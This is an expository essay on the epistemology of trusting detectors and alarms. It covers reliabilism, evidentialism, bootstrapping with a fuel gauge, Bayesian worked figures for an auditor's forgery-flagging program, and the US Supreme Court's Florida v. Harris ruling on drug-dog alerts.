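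Reliabilism was attractive because Goldman hoped it would explain justification without notions such as evidence, which a theory built on evidential probability can't do. Comesaña accepts this, since he thinks that theories that keep Goldman's ambition give wrong verdicts. He calls his own theory neither evidentialist nor reliabilist. It departs from evidentialism by allowing some beliefs to be justified without resting on evidence. When the auditor sees the red mark, her experience gives her "there is a red mark" as evidence, and she needs no further evidence for it. Borchert, in *Reflection, Fallibilism, and Doublethink*, contrasts this with the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that experience provides a proposition as evidence only if the person thereby knows it. Comesaña requires only that experience justify the person in believing it. If a faulty screen showed the auditor a mark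 that the program never made, Comesaña could still count "there is a red mark" among her evidence, but Williamson could not.

Comesaña holds that a conclusion drawn from evidence must not become further evidence, which matters for anybody who builds a finding in steps. Suppose that belief requires a probability of 85%. The auditor's evidence makes it 90% probable that the bill is forged, and if it is forged, there is a 90% chance that the employee knew. If she adds "the bill is forged" to her evidence, she will conclude that the employee is 90% likely to have knowingly submitted a forgery. The correct figure is 90% of 90%, or 81%, which is below the threshold.

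### A process the person can use

Beddor (2021), in *Reasons for Reliabilism*, wants to give evidence a place in reliabilism without giving up Goldman's ambition. He does this by explaining what it is to have a reason. Something a person perceives is a reason for them to believe a proposition if a reliable process is available to them that tends to lead from that perception to that belief. One proposition is a reason for them to believe another if they have a reason to believe the first and a conditionally reliable process available that leads from it to the other. He suggests that a process is available to a person if they can use it, and that a reason is stronger the more reliable the process is. He objects to simply requiring both a reliable process and supporting evidence, because this leaves support unexplained and gives no reason why justification should need both.

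This gives the right result for the trainee without appealing to evidential probability. He sees the symptoms but cannot infer the condition from them. He could look them up in a textbook, but that would give him new evidence. After he attends the lecture on the condition, the same symptoms give him a reason to believe that the patient has it. He has gained the ability to make the inference, although the symptoms' objective connection with the condition is unchanged.

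The theory is harder to apply to an auditor who habitually trusts alarms because, unlike the trainee, she already has a process that leads from the signal to the belief. Beddor's condition rules out the trainee's guess, but if the program is accurate and forgeries are common enough, it allows that the mark gives the auditor a reason to believe that the bill is forged. This holds even if she acquired the habit from watching films about computers and it is reliable only by luck. In the office where the program marks bills at random, the same habit gives her no such reason.

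A reliabilist may object to describing the auditor's habit as trust in this particular program. Lyons has proposed describing a process by the mental algorithm that produces the belief and the psychological variables that affect it, such as how the person allocates attention. If the auditor reacts in the same way to every machine that flashes red, her process is trusting alarms in general, and its reliability depends on all the alarms she would trust, including car alarms and pop-up virus warnings. On this description, one program's performance alone doesn't determine whether her belief is justified.

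One of Beddor's own cases raises a problem for the idea of availability. Harry sees a tree and believes that it is there. He is also very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger, in his sceptical period, would advise, and if he used this ability he would suspend judgment about the tree. Harry's belief still seems justified, because he has no good reason to use the ability. Beddor uses the case against Goldman's account of defeat. His own account handles the case because Harry's prediction is about Unger's advice and gives no reason to doubt that the tree is there. But if an available process can't take justification away when a person has no good reason to use it, it is not obvious why such a process, including the auditor's habit, should provide any. Beddor could answer that requiring a good reason to use each process would start another regress like the one Comesaña described.

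The theory handles information about the detector better, since it allows one defeater to defeat another. Suppose one technician tells the auditor that coffee stains cause the marks, and a colleague then explains that this was true only of an older version. Following Pollock, Beddor calculates the outcome in rounds. All three reasons stand at the start. In the next round, the technician's remark defeats the mark and the colleague's correction defeats the remark. In the third, no remaining reason counts against the mark, so it is restored, and it stays restored in every later round. If the mark was a reason to begin with, the auditor has that reason again.

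### Gin, petrol and possessed reasons

The trainee's situation also raises a question about reasons for action. The patient will recover fully only if he gets a certain drug today, and his symptoms show that he needs it. In one sense there is a reason to give him the drug, and a consultant would say so after a glance at him. But a trainee who gave it on a whim would be acting recklessly.

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. Williams thought it more natural to say that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has. The man's belief would explain why he drank it, but the fact that it is petrol is a strong reason not to drink it.

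Later writers distinguish two senses of "having a reason". A fact can count in favour of an action whether or not anyone knows it, and a consideration can make an action sensible from a person's point of view. The philosopher Mark Schroeder calls these objective and subjective reasons. He argues that a subjective reason need not be an objective reason that the person has noticed. The man with the petrol has a subjective reason to drink, with no objective reason behind it.

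The philosopher Errol Lord has argued that to possess a reason, a person must be in a position to know the relevant fact and must also know how to use it as a reason for the response in question. The trainee can see the symptoms as well as the consultant can, but he does not know how to use them as a reason for giving the drug, so on Lord's view he does not possess that reason. He does possess a reason to call the consultant, since he can tell that the patient is ill and that he doesn't know why.

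The auditor's position is similar. If her program is accurate, the fact that an accurate program has marked the bill is a strong reason to believe that the bill is forged, but she doesn't possess that reason. She has only the fact that a program of unknown accuracy has marked it, together with what she knows about programs. That may still support the belief, and one can calculate how strongly.

### The calculation with unknown rates

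Suppose, as before, that 5% of the receipts are forged. The auditor thinks the program is equally likely to be good or useless. A good program marks 90% of forgeries and 5% of genuine receipts, and a useless one marks half of all receipts at random. Assume also that the program's quality is independent of whether a given receipt is forged.

A forged bill has a 70% chance of being marked, the average of 90% and 50%. A genuine bill has a 27.5% chance, the average of 5% and 50%. The likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.275, or about 2.5. Multiplying the initial odds of 1/19 by this ratio gives odds of about 0.134, or a probability of about 12% that a marked bill is forged.

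A red mark is evidence about the program as well as about the bill, because the useless program marks 50% of all bills, whereas the good one marks 9.25% (4.5% that are forged and 4.75% that are genuine). After a red mark, the auditor's confidence that the program is good should therefore fall from 50% to 9.25/(9.25 + 50), or about 16%. The 12% probability that the bill is forged comes from giving a weight of 16% to the good program's figure of 49% and a weight of 84% to the useless program's figure of 5%. Averaging the two likelihood ratios, 18 and 1, would give 9.5 and a probability of 33%, which is wrong because it ignores how much more often the useless program marks bills.

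How much an alarm is worth depends on how likely the detector is to be bad and on what a bad one would do.

| What the auditor thinks of the program | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a marked bill is forged |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly good | 18 | 49% |
| 90% likely to be good, otherwise marks half of all bills at random | 9.1 | 32% |
| 50% likely to be good, otherwise marks half of all bills at random | 2.5 | 12% |
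| 50% likely to be good, otherwise marks 5% of all bills at random | 9.5 | 33% |
| 50% likely to be good, otherwise inverted | 1 | 5% |

An inverted program marks exactly the bills that a good one would leave unmarked, so it marks 10% of forgeries and 95% of genuine bills. If the program is as likely to be inverted as good, forged and genuine bills both have a 50% chance of being marked, and the auditor learns nothing about a bill from its mark. She can usually discount this possibility because she knows what the program is for. Even then, if she is 90% sure that the program is good, a mark raises the probability of forgery only to 32%.

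The independence assumption can fail. If dishonest employees learn which offices have a useless program, forgery will be more common there. Suppose 8% of receipts are forged in offices with a useless program and 2% in offices with a good one, so that the average is still 5%. A mark then raises the probability to about 10% instead of 12%.

The result also shows a problem with treating high probability as support, one that Comesaña noted in his own earlier theory. After the mark, the bill still has an 88% chance of being genuine. If belief requires a probability of 85%, the theory implies that the auditor can justifiably believe the bill is genuine because of a mark that counts against it. The problem disappears if the theory concerns degrees of confidence instead of beliefs. Lowering one's confidence that the bill is genuine from 95% to 88% is a sensible response to a weak alarm.

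A reliabilist can also approve of the 12%. Beddor suggests assessing processes that produce degrees of confidence by how accurate those degrees tend to be. One measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a person's confidence and the truth, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. Across many offices like the auditor's, half with good programs and half with useless ones, 12% confidence that a marked bill is forged scores about 0.104 on average. Ignoring the mark and staying at 5% scores about 0.109, and being certain that every marked bill is forged scores 0.88. Using the mark therefore makes the auditor's confidence slightly more accurate, but trusting it completely would make it much less accurate.

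None of this settles whether she should start from an even chance that the program is good. On the most permissive form of Bayesianism, she could start out certain that it was, provided her degrees of confidence were consistent with one another. To illustrate the problem, Beddor follows the philosopher Daniel Greco in imagining someone who starts out certain that hidden space invaders make tin hats necessary. No evidence consistent with that idea will ever change this person's mind. Comesaña would say that evidential probability sets the right starting point, and Beddor would say that it must come from a reliable process. Neither answer supplies a number, so the auditor would do well to try several starting probabilities.

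### The threshold for acting

An action can be worth taking at a probability far too low for belief. Suppose that it costs C whether or not the condition is present, and brings a benefit B only if it is. If the probability of the condition is p, the expected gain is p × B − C. Acting is better than doing nothing when this is above zero, which means:

p > C/B

Suppose the auditor could spend an hour going through the hotel's records with its manager. This would cost £34 and, if the bill is forged, would prove it and recover the £340. The inquiry is worth its cost if the probability of forgery is above 34/340, or 10%. The mark raises that probability from 5% to about 12%, and the expected benefit from £17 to about £40. She now has a reason to inquire that she did not have before, although she should still think the bill is probably genuine.

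The inquiry is only narrowly worthwhile. If the records would expose only 80% of forgeries, the expected benefit when a bill is forged would fall to £272 and the threshold would rise to 12.5%, just above the probability the alarm provides. Even at the original threshold, the inquiry is worthwhile only if she initially gave the program at least a 41% chance of being good. If a five-minute telephone call costs £3 and would settle the matter, the threshold for calling is below 1%. Even an unmarked bill has about a 2% chance of being forged, so she has reason to telephone about every bill, whether or not the alarm marked it.

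These thresholds depend on the probability given what the auditor knows. If the program later turns out to have been marking bills at random, it was still reasonable for the auditor to check the records. The same goes for the trainee who calls the consultant about symptoms that turn out to be harmless.

With an accusation, most of the cost falls on the employee if it is false. Let G be the good that a correct accusation does and H the harm that a false one does. Accusing is better than not accusing when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × H, or:

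p > H/(G + H)

This is the same rule as before, with H as the cost and G + H as the benefit, since a correct accusation does good and also avoids the harm of a false one. If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 90%. At a probability of 12%, accusing the employee would make sense only if a correct accusation did more than about seven times as much good as a false one did harm. That is hard to believe when a £340 hotel bill and somebody's job are at stake. Even a mark from the program with known good rates would raise the probability only to 49%, far short of 90%.

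The inquiry can provide evidence that the alarm does not. Suppose the hotel's records are imperfect after all, and the manager finds no trace of the stay in 95% of cases where the bill is forged and in 2% of cases where it is genuine. The likelihood ratio of finding no trace is then 47.5. If the errors in the records are unrelated to the program, finding no trace raises the odds of forgery from 0.134 to about 6.4, a probability of about 86%. The auditor could then justify much more work on the case, such as asking the employee for a card statement, but not an accusation, for which she needs 90%.

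## The fuel gauge checked only against itself

How far a red mark should change the auditor's belief depends on how likely she thought the program was to be good before she saw the mark. She might try to find out whether it is good by watching it work. If it marks forty bills and all forty are forgeries, it is presumably a good program, but she needs a way to tell that they are forgeries. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel used the example of a driver and her fuel gauge to describe a way that would not help her.

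### Roxanne's perfect record

In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) describes Roxanne, whose fuel gauge is reliable, though she has no reason to believe that it is or that it isn't. She can't see into the tank and can't remember whether she filled it recently. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. Because the reading matches this belief, she infers that the gauge is right. On the second day it reads "¼", and she reasons in the same way. By the tenth day she has a record of ten correct readings out of ten and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

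Philosophers call this bootstrapping, which means concluding that a source is reliable from a track record built only from its own reports. Most agree that something is wrong with it. Roxanne would have compiled the same perfect record with a needle that moved at random, because she compared each reading only with the belief she had just formed from it.

Vogel meant the case as an objection to reliabilism, which seems to approve of every step. Briesen explains why in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". She then trusts the gauge and believes that the tank is full, which is a reliable process because the gauge in fact works. Deducing a conclusion from justified beliefs is also reliable, and reliabilists usually agree that generalising from a long track record is too. Roxanne has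 no defeater either, since she has no evidence against the gauge. Titelbaum adds in *Tell Me You Love Me* that counting her mere lack of evidence for the gauge's reliability as a defeater would be contrary to the spirit of reliabilism.

An evidentialist can say that Roxanne isn't justified in believing the tank is full, because a reading from a gauge of unknown accuracy is too little evidence. But not every evidentialist has to say this. Some philosophers think that people may trust what they see or hear unless they have a reason to doubt it, and anyone who extends that view to gauges has the same problem as the reliabilist.

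### What a dipstick adds

Roxanne could instead have checked the tank with an accurate dipstick. Suppose she initially thinks her gauge is equally likely to be good or broken. A good gauge shows the right level 95% of the time, while a broken one shows one of five levels at random and so is right 20% of the time. If the dipstick agrees with the gauge, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, and her confidence that the gauge is good should rise from 50% to 4.75/5.75, about 83%. If the dipstick disagrees, the ratio is 0.05/0.80, or 1/16, and her confidence should fall to about 6%.

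| What Roxanne has to go on | Probability that the gauge is good |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| One dipstick agreement | 83% |
| Two agreements | 96% |
| Three agreements | 99% |
| Two agreements and one disagreement | 59% |
| One disagreement | 6% |
| Any number of readings without a dipstick | 50% |

To see why unchecked readings add nothing, suppose Roxanne's brother uses and refills the car so erratically that each of the five fuel levels is equally likely every day, whatever the level was the day before. A good gauge will correctly read "full" on 19% of days (95% of the 20% on which the tank is full) and wrongly read "full" on another 1%. The total is 20%, the same as for a broken gauge. The same is true of the other readings, so any sequence of readings is as likely from a good gauge as from a broken one.

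Roxanne's ten "agreements" should leave the odds even. If she counted them as dipstick checks, she would multiply the odds by 4.75 ten times and reach nearly six million to one in favour of the gauge.

Her belief about the tank was also premature. With even odds on the gauge, a reading of "full" makes it only 57.5% likely that the tank is full. If she had started out 95% confident in the gauge, the reading would make a full tank about 91% likely, which is enough for belief if belief requires 85%. She could also believe on each of the ten days that the gauge was right that day. But the probability that it was right on all ten days is only about 57%, and her confidence that the gauge is good remains at 95%. Someone with good reason to trust a gauge can use it to learn about the tank, but she can't learn whether the gauge is good by using it in this way.

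Titelbaum suggests bringing Roxanne's brother into the story. If Roxanne knew that nobody had touched the car overnight, and the needle had moved by morning, that would be evidence against the gauge. Even without a dipstick, she could check the readings against something she knew independently. Such indirect checks matter when nobody knows the true state of any case.

### Must reliability come first?

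Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that bootstrapping is a problem for any theory, including reliabilism, on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. He called this basic knowledge. If Roxanne can have basic knowledge of how full her tank is, she seems able to reason her way to knowing that her gauge is reliable, which would be far too easy.

The alternative is to require that people know a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it. Melchior uses thermometers to show the problem with this requirement in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*. To learn the temperature from one thermometer, you must first know that it is reliable. You might check it against a second, but then you must first know that the second is reliable, which takes a third. If every source, including eyesight and memory, needs another source to establish its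 reliability, nobody can learn anything. Cohen's dilemma is therefore that either we can know too easily that a source is reliable, or we can't know anything. The same dilemma arises for justified belief.

Cohen also described a quicker kind of easy knowledge, which needs no track record. A table looks red, so you believe that it is red. If it is red, it isn't a white table under red lights, so you conclude that too, though you haven't looked at the lights. In the same way, the auditor could infer from the program's mark that the bill is forged, and hence that it isn't a genuine bill the program marked by mistake.

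The figures for the program with known rates show what is wrong with her inference. Of 2,000 receipts, 95 were genuine bills that the program marked. Before she looks at the screen, the probability that a given bill is one of these is just under 5%. Once she sees the mark, it rises to 95/185, or about 51%. The mark makes a false alarm much more likely, so it can't be her reason for ruling one out. Barnett distinguishes two principles. Under the first, a person who is justified in believing something also has some justification for whatever she can see follows from it. Under the second, she can get that justification by making the inference. If an auditor is justified in believing that the bill is forged, then by the first principle she must have justification for ruling out a false alarm, but she needs to have got it from somewhere other than the mark.

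Several philosophers accept basic knowledge despite the consequences. James Van Cleve argues that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism, and he would rather put up with bootstrapping. Others deny even the weaker of Barnett's two principles, usually called closure. Titelbaum explains how this might work. When Roxanne asks how much fuel she has, she considers only possibilities in which the gauge is right, and relative to those she is justified in believing what it reads. When she asks whether the gauge is reliable, she has to consider possibilities in which it is wrong, and relative to those she is not justified in believing that it is reliable. The drawback, Melchior points out, is that a person could know that the temperature is 73 degrees and that the thermometer reads 73, see that the reading must therefore be true, and still not know that it is true.

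On the other side, Crispin Wright requires evidence of reliability for ordinary sources such as gauges, but he stops the regress at a few fundamental sources, such as perception, which we are entitled to accept as reliable without evidence. Cohen came to a related view in *Suppositional reasoning and perceptual justification* (2016), where he argues that we have justification for believing that perception is reliable before we have any experience. Ernest Sosa likewise thinks that we may trust our senses by default but "need a rational basis for accepting the deliverances of our instruments".

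Melchior finds it hard to see what, apart from their actual reliability, could justify treating senses and instruments differently. One difference is that people can check an instrument with their senses but have nothing outside their senses to check them all against. This makes Cohen's dilemma much less pressing for an auditor than for a philosopher who wants to refute scepticism, though it does not prove that the senses deserve trust. If the auditor demands evidence about the program before she believes its marks, she will not have to doubt everything else, and she can still look at the bill and telephone the hotel.

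Reliabilists can also let trust come first without approving of Roxanne's conclusion. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, extends reliabilism to the confidence people have before they have any evidence. On his theory, this initial confidence is justified only if it tends to be accurate enough across situations relevantly similar to the person's own, and the ideal degree of confidence in a claim is the share of those situations in which it is true. If Roxanne's gauge is good in 95% of them, she should ideally start out 95% confident that it is good. Beddor also shows that, for someone with ideal starting confidence who learns only truths and knows what she has learned, the most reliable way to respond to new evidence is to follow Bayes' theorem. Applied to Roxanne, this means that ten unchecked readings should leave her at 95%. She may be justified in trusting the gauge from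 the first day, but bootstrapping adds no justification. Evidentialists will object that Roxanne has no evidence for the initial 95%, much as BonJour objected to Norman's belief about the President.

### Tests that cannot go badly

Titelbaum looks for the fault in Roxanne's investigation as a whole. He appeals to an old idea that "some risk must attach to any reward," meaning that an investigation can support a claim only if it could also have undermined it.

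In Titelbaum's example, the King of England has heard from an unreliable source that Giacomo, a visiting jester, is a ladies' man. The King orders Giacomo to entertain the court with tales of his conquests. If Giacomo has made any, the tales must be true, and if not, he must invent convincing ones. Disobedience is punishable by death, so the King knows that he will hear nothing to make him doubt the rumour. Giacomo is a ladies' man, and all his tales are true. A theory that lets the King believe each tale because it comes from a reliable speaker also lets him conclude that the rumour is right. Titelbaum thinks this is absurd, because the King has only ordered favourable evidence.

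Titelbaum calls such an inquiry a no-lose investigation. Before it starts, the person is not justified in believing the claim, but she knows that the investigation will justify her in believing it if it is true and will not justify her in denying it. He argues that no correct theory of justification allows this, apart from odd cases such as those involving memory loss. Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and objected that a person's way of knowing that she is conscious can also give only one answer, yet it seems perfectly good. Titelbaum replies that nobody ever lacks justification for believing that she is conscious and then sets out to acquire it.

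Probability theory supports Titelbaum here. Before Roxanne uses the dipstick, there is a 57.5% chance that it will agree with the gauge and raise her confidence to 83%, and a 42.5% chance that it will disagree and lower her confidence to 6%. Weighted by their chances, the two resulting confidence levels average about 50%, her starting point. This average must equal the starting confidence for any test, so a test that cannot lower her confidence cannot raise it either.

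However, Titelbaum's definition is all or nothing, so it doesn't cover a test that could go badly but hardly ever would. Such a test may be nearly worthless, and the likelihood ratio covers that case.

### Where the reasoning breaks

Briesen defends reliabilism by arguing that bootstrapping is itself an unreliable process. People who bootstrap with a gauge will always conclude that it is reliable, whether or not it is. If half of all gauges are broken, they will be wrong half the time. If 95% of gauges are good, they will be right 95% of the time, but they would do just as well by declaring every gauge reliable without looking at it.

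Vogel had anticipated this defence and raised several objections to it. One was a form of the generality problem, which Briesen says reliabilists have to solve anyway. Vogel also thought that reliabilists need circular reasoning to answer the sceptic. Briesen replies that they can explain how beliefs about the world can be justified without circular reasoning, since reliable formation is enough for justification. He concedes that they seem to need circular reasoning to show that those beliefs are justified.

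Vogel's remaining objection was that a chain of reliable steps should be reliable, so the defender of reliabilism has to say which step fails. Jonathan Weisberg's answer is a restriction on inductive reasoning that he calls No Feedback. Roughly, you can't use conclusions you inferred from your evidence as further evidence for something the original evidence would not support by itself. Roxanne's original evidence is a list of gauge readings, which is no evidence that the gauge is reliable. She reaches that conclusion only by adding her conclusions about the tank to her evidence. According to Briesen, her final generalisation is the step that violates the restriction.

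In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) reply that such a general ban is unwarranted and unwelcome, and that more modest restrictions would block the argument against reliabilism. They draw on Clark Glymour's argument, from an older debate in the philosophy of science, that scientists may use parts of a theory to test the same theory as long as the data could have counted against it. For example, the law relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature contains a constant. A physicist can assume the law, calculate the constant from one set of measurements and check whether a second set gives the same value. It might not, so this is a real test. Roxanne's procedure can't fail in this way. A defender of Weisberg might answer that the two sets of measurements support the law by themselves, so the physicist isn't relying on feedback.

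Glymour's condition has the same limitation as Titelbaum's. Douven and Meijs (2006) observe in *Bootstrap confirmation made quantitative* that Glymour's theory determines whether evidence confirms a hypothesis but not to what degree.

Restrictions on the last step also fail to solve some versions of the problem. Titelbaum imagines that Roxanne knows her gauge is either always right or always wrong. A single "correct" reading then lets her deduce, without generalising, that it is always right. Barnett adds that if Roxanne were justified in believing that her gauge made no errors in ten days, it would be strange to forbid her to conclude that it is reliable.

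Barnett therefore thinks the mistake comes at the beginning, when a person trusts a source without already having justification for believing that it is reliable. In his view, such trust is unjustified on any matter, and using a source to confirm its own reliability is only a special case. In his other example, Raymond visits an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight, and the stranger says yes. If the three types were initially equally likely, the probability that the stranger is a knight rises from 33% to 40%, because half of the fools would have said no. But every knave would also have said yes, so Raymond still isn't justified in trusting the stranger's answer.

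The gauge figures support Barnett's diagnosis in Roxanne's case. With even odds on the gauge, she was not justified in believing that the tank was full, which is enough to block her reasoning. But his diagnosis is incomplete, because if she had started out 95% confident in the gauge, she could have justifiably believed each reading and still learned nothing about the gauge. Titelbaum's diagnosis covers both cases.

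### Sound reasoning that persuades nobody

A few philosophers, including Peter Markie, think the only thing wrong with bootstrapping is that it can't persuade anyone who doubts the source. Cohen replied that the reasoning would not persuade him even if he had nobody to argue with. Michael Bergmann holds that bootstrapping is objectionable if the person doubts the source or ought to, and harmless otherwise.

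Melchior (2020), in *The persuasiveness puzzle about bootstrapping*, explains that people who doubt a source usually suspend judgment about what it reports, so they never accept the premises that bootstrapping needs. People who are unaware of a source can't doubt it. Young children, for example, believe what they see for years before they can consider, at around four, whether their senses are accurate. Their later belief that their senses are reliable rests largely on what those senses have told them, which Melchior regards as a complex form of bootstrapping. He leaves open whether it yields knowledge.

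This view is somewhat plausible for the senses, but it doesn't help with a gauge. If Roxanne is 95% sure of her gauge, she has hardly any doubt to overcome, yet ten more readings give her no reason to be surer. The view helps an auditor even less, because she has already asked whether the program is accurate and will have to defend a finding before people who are entitled to ask the same question.

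### When the reviewer believes the alarm

An auditor who reviews the program's alarms can come close to using the program's own output as proof that the program is right, though she would never write that down as her reason. Suppose the charity's auditor examines each bill the program marks and logs it as "confirmed" if she judges it to be forged. After a year she has confirmed 90% of the marks, and she reports that the program is 90% accurate.

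Her figure depends on whether the bill or the red mark convinced her. A slightly crooked letterhead that she would ignore on an unmarked bill may look like a sign of forgery on a marked one. If the mark leads her to write "confirmed" nine times out of ten whatever the bill is like, her log will show 90% for any program, even though the good program's marks are right 49% of the time and the useless program's only 5%.

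Most reviewers are probably less suggestible than that. Suppose the auditor confirms 95% of the marked bills that are forged but also 60% of those that are genuine. She will confirm about 77% of the good program's marks and about 62% of the useless program's, so one "confirmed" has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.25 in favour of the good program. The auditor began 50% confident that the program was good and fell to about 16% after a single red mark. Confirming that mark should raise her confidence to about 19%.

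Now suppose she phones the hotel and gets a correct answer that doesn't depend on the mark. Her confidence that the program is good should rise from 16% to about 64% if the hotel says it never issued the bill, and fall to about 9% if the hotel says the bill is genuine. The call checks the program as a dipstick checks a fuel gauge, because its result depends on the bill and can count against the program.

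A long enough log might distinguish a program with 77% of its marks confirmed from one with 62%. But to interpret the log, the auditor would have to know how easily a mark persuades her, which she can't learn from the log itself. She would do better to give a colleague a mixture of marked and unmarked bills with the marks removed. The colleague's mistakes would then have nothing to do with the program's. Including unmarked bills also helps to estimate the hit rate, since forgeries that the program missed never appear in a log of its alarms.

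The problem gets harder to spot when the supplier publishes figures from many offices. If a hundred offices send it their logs, it can truthfully advertise that professional auditors have confirmed 90% of the program's alarms. An auditor in another office may take this for the validation she has been looking for. She would need to ask whether the reviewers could see the red marks when they decided.

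## The drug dog in Florida v. Harris

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled on how much the police must prove about a drug-sniffing dog's accuracy before they rely on its alarm. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, held that a certificate or a recent training course is normally enough. The Florida Supreme Court had also demanded records of how often the dog's alarms in the field had led to drugs.

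### Two alerts at one door handle

On 24 June 2006, William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer in Liberty County, Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its licence plate had expired. Harris was shaking and breathing rapidly, and had an open can of beer in the cup holder. When he refused to let Wheetley search the truck, Wheetley fetched Aldo, a German shepherd trained to detect methamphetamine, marijuana, cocaine, heroin and ecstasy, and walked him round the outside. Aldo gave an alert, the handlers' term for a dog's alarm, at the driver's door handle.

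Wheetley searched the truck, mainly because of the alert, and found none of the five drugs. He did find 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches, hydrochloric acid, antifreeze and iodine crystals, all ingredients for methamphetamine. Harris admitted that he regularly made the drug at home and could not go more than a few days without using it. The State charged him with possessing pseudoephedrine to make methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again for a broken brake light. Aldo alerted at the same door handle, but the search turned up nothing of interest.

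Whether Aldo was right depends on what an alert is supposed to indicate. Wheetley attributed the alerts to the smell of methamphetamine that Harris had left on the handle. If he was correct, Aldo was right both times that a drug could be smelled there. If an alert indicates that the truck contains one of the five drugs, Aldo was wrong both times. If it indicates that a search will produce evidence of a crime, he was right the first time and wrong the second.

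Harris asked the trial court to exclude the evidence, and the hearing covered the training and records of Wheetley's dog, Aldo. Aldo had taken a 120-hour course in 2004 with a different handler. That year he also received a one-year certificate from Drug Beat, a private company. The certificate had expired by the first stop, but Florida law did not require one. Wheetley and Aldo had since completed a 40-hour course together, and they trained for four hours a week. Wheetley hid drugs in some vehicles or buildings but not in others. His training logs showed that Aldo always found the drugs and performed "satisfactorily" every day. Wheetley kept records of Aldo's work on the road only when an alert led to an arrest.

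The training logs are good evidence of a high hit rate, but a dog that alerted at every vehicle would also find all the hidden drugs. Wheetley did not count false alarms in training or explain whether Aldo could still be rated "satisfactory" after one. His field records left out false alarms too, because they included only arrests. The false-alarm rate, which matters more when few cars contain drugs, therefore remained unknown. Wheetley had also hidden the training drugs himself, so he could have unintentionally given the dog hints.

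### What probable cause requires

To search the truck without Harris's consent, Wheetley needed probable cause under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. An officer has probable cause if the facts available to him would justify a reasonably cautious person in believing that a search will find contraband or evidence of a crime. The Supreme Court requires a "fair probability" but has always refused to set a numerical threshold. It has said that standards such as preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) have no place in the decision.

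Although the definition mentions belief, the standard is therefore closer to a reason to inquire than to a justification for believing the car contains drugs. Suppose that 5% of the cars an officer stops contain drugs, and that his dog alerts at 95% of those and at 10% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 9.5, and an alert raises the probability of drugs to about 33%. The officer should still think the car is probably clean. But if a fruitless search does a third as much harm as a successful one does good, he has a reason to search whenever the probability of drugs is above 25%, as it is here.

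The wording of the standard puts more weight on the officer's point of view than on the dog's actual accuracy. EPIC, a privacy organisation that supported Harris, cites a 1949 version, which refers to facts within the officers' own knowledge and "reasonably trustworthy information". Kagan added that courts do not judge probable cause by what a search turns up. Finding pills in the first search and nothing in the second therefore had no bearing on whether either search was lawful.

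The dog's accuracy becomes relevant at the hearing, where the prosecution has to show that the dog is reliable and the defendant may call expert witnesses to show that it isn't. Those witnesses may know things that the officer could not have known. Suppose an officer had every reason to trust his dog, but an expert later discovered that the certifying company had used contaminated samples and passed dogs that could not detect drugs. The officer had probable cause if the test is what he knew, but not if it is how accurate the dog was, and Kagan's opinion leaves open which test should prevail.

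### A presumption that the police must earn

The trial court found probable cause and an intermediate court agreed, but the Florida Supreme Court reversed. It required the prosecution to produce the dog's training and certification records with an explanation of what they meant, field records including alerts after which nobody found drugs, evidence of the handler's training, and anything else the officer knew about the dog's reliability. The court did not trust training and certification alone because they do not rule out false alerts, handler mistakes, or alerts to the smell of drugs that are no longer there. It also noted that neither Florida nor the country as a whole had a uniform standard for certifying drug dogs. It concluded that an officer who, like Wheetley, kept no full field records could never have sufficient cause to think his dog reliable.

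Kagan objected that this turned a flexible standard into a checklist, on which one missing item would defeat the prosecution however strong its other evidence was. A newly trained dog, for instance, would fail because it has no field record. She held instead that a court can presume a dog's alert provides probable cause if a genuine organisation has certified the dog after testing it in a controlled setting, or if the dog has no certificate but has recently passed a training programme that tested its ability to find drugs. The Court upheld the search of Harris's truck on the second ground, because Aldo's certificate had expired. Later that year, in *Harris v. State* (2013), the Florida Supreme Court disapproved two earlier Florida decisions to the extent that they conflicted with the ruling.

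A defendant can rebut the presumption by arguing that the tests were too lax or badly designed, that the dog or handler did poorly in them, or that something was wrong with the particular alert. Most of these arguments are undercutting defeaters. Evidence that the officer prompted the dog, for example, removes the alert's value as a sign of drugs without showing that the car was clean. The presumption applies only if the dog has passed a test, unlike the presumption that English courts applied to computers in the Post Office cases.

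The arrangement is weak because the police hold most of the evidence a defendant would need. Harris could not show how often Aldo's alerts had led to nothing, because Wheetley had not recorded it. Kagan's rule counted that gap against Harris, whereas Florida's had counted it against the prosecution. In the Supreme Court, Harris's lawyers raised good questions, including whether Aldo's training had used enough blind tests, in which the handler doesn't know where the drugs are. Kagan held that it was too late to raise them because they had not done so in the trial court.

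### How each school would judge the ruling

For a reliabilist, whether Wheetley's belief was justified depends on how often inferring drugs from such alerts leads to a true belief, not on whether Aldo's certificate was current. Wheetley could have been justified without any paperwork if Aldo was accurate and enough of the vehicles he sniffed contained drugs. But a new certificate would not have helped if Aldo tended to alert wherever Wheetley was already suspicious. A reliabilist can still defend Kagan's presumption as a rule for courts, which can't observe reliability directly and have to go by signs of it. The strength of that defence depends on how well passing a test predicts accuracy on the road.

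Some reliabilists about knowledge also require what Beddor describes as sensitivity, a condition proposed by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Roughly, a person knows something only if they would not have believed it by the same method if it had been false. Suppose there had been methamphetamine in Harris's truck after all. If Harris had left it at home that day, its smell would still have been on the door handle, and Wheetley would still have believed it was in the truck. On Nozick's condition, Wheetley would therefore not have known that the methamphetamine was there, even though he was right.

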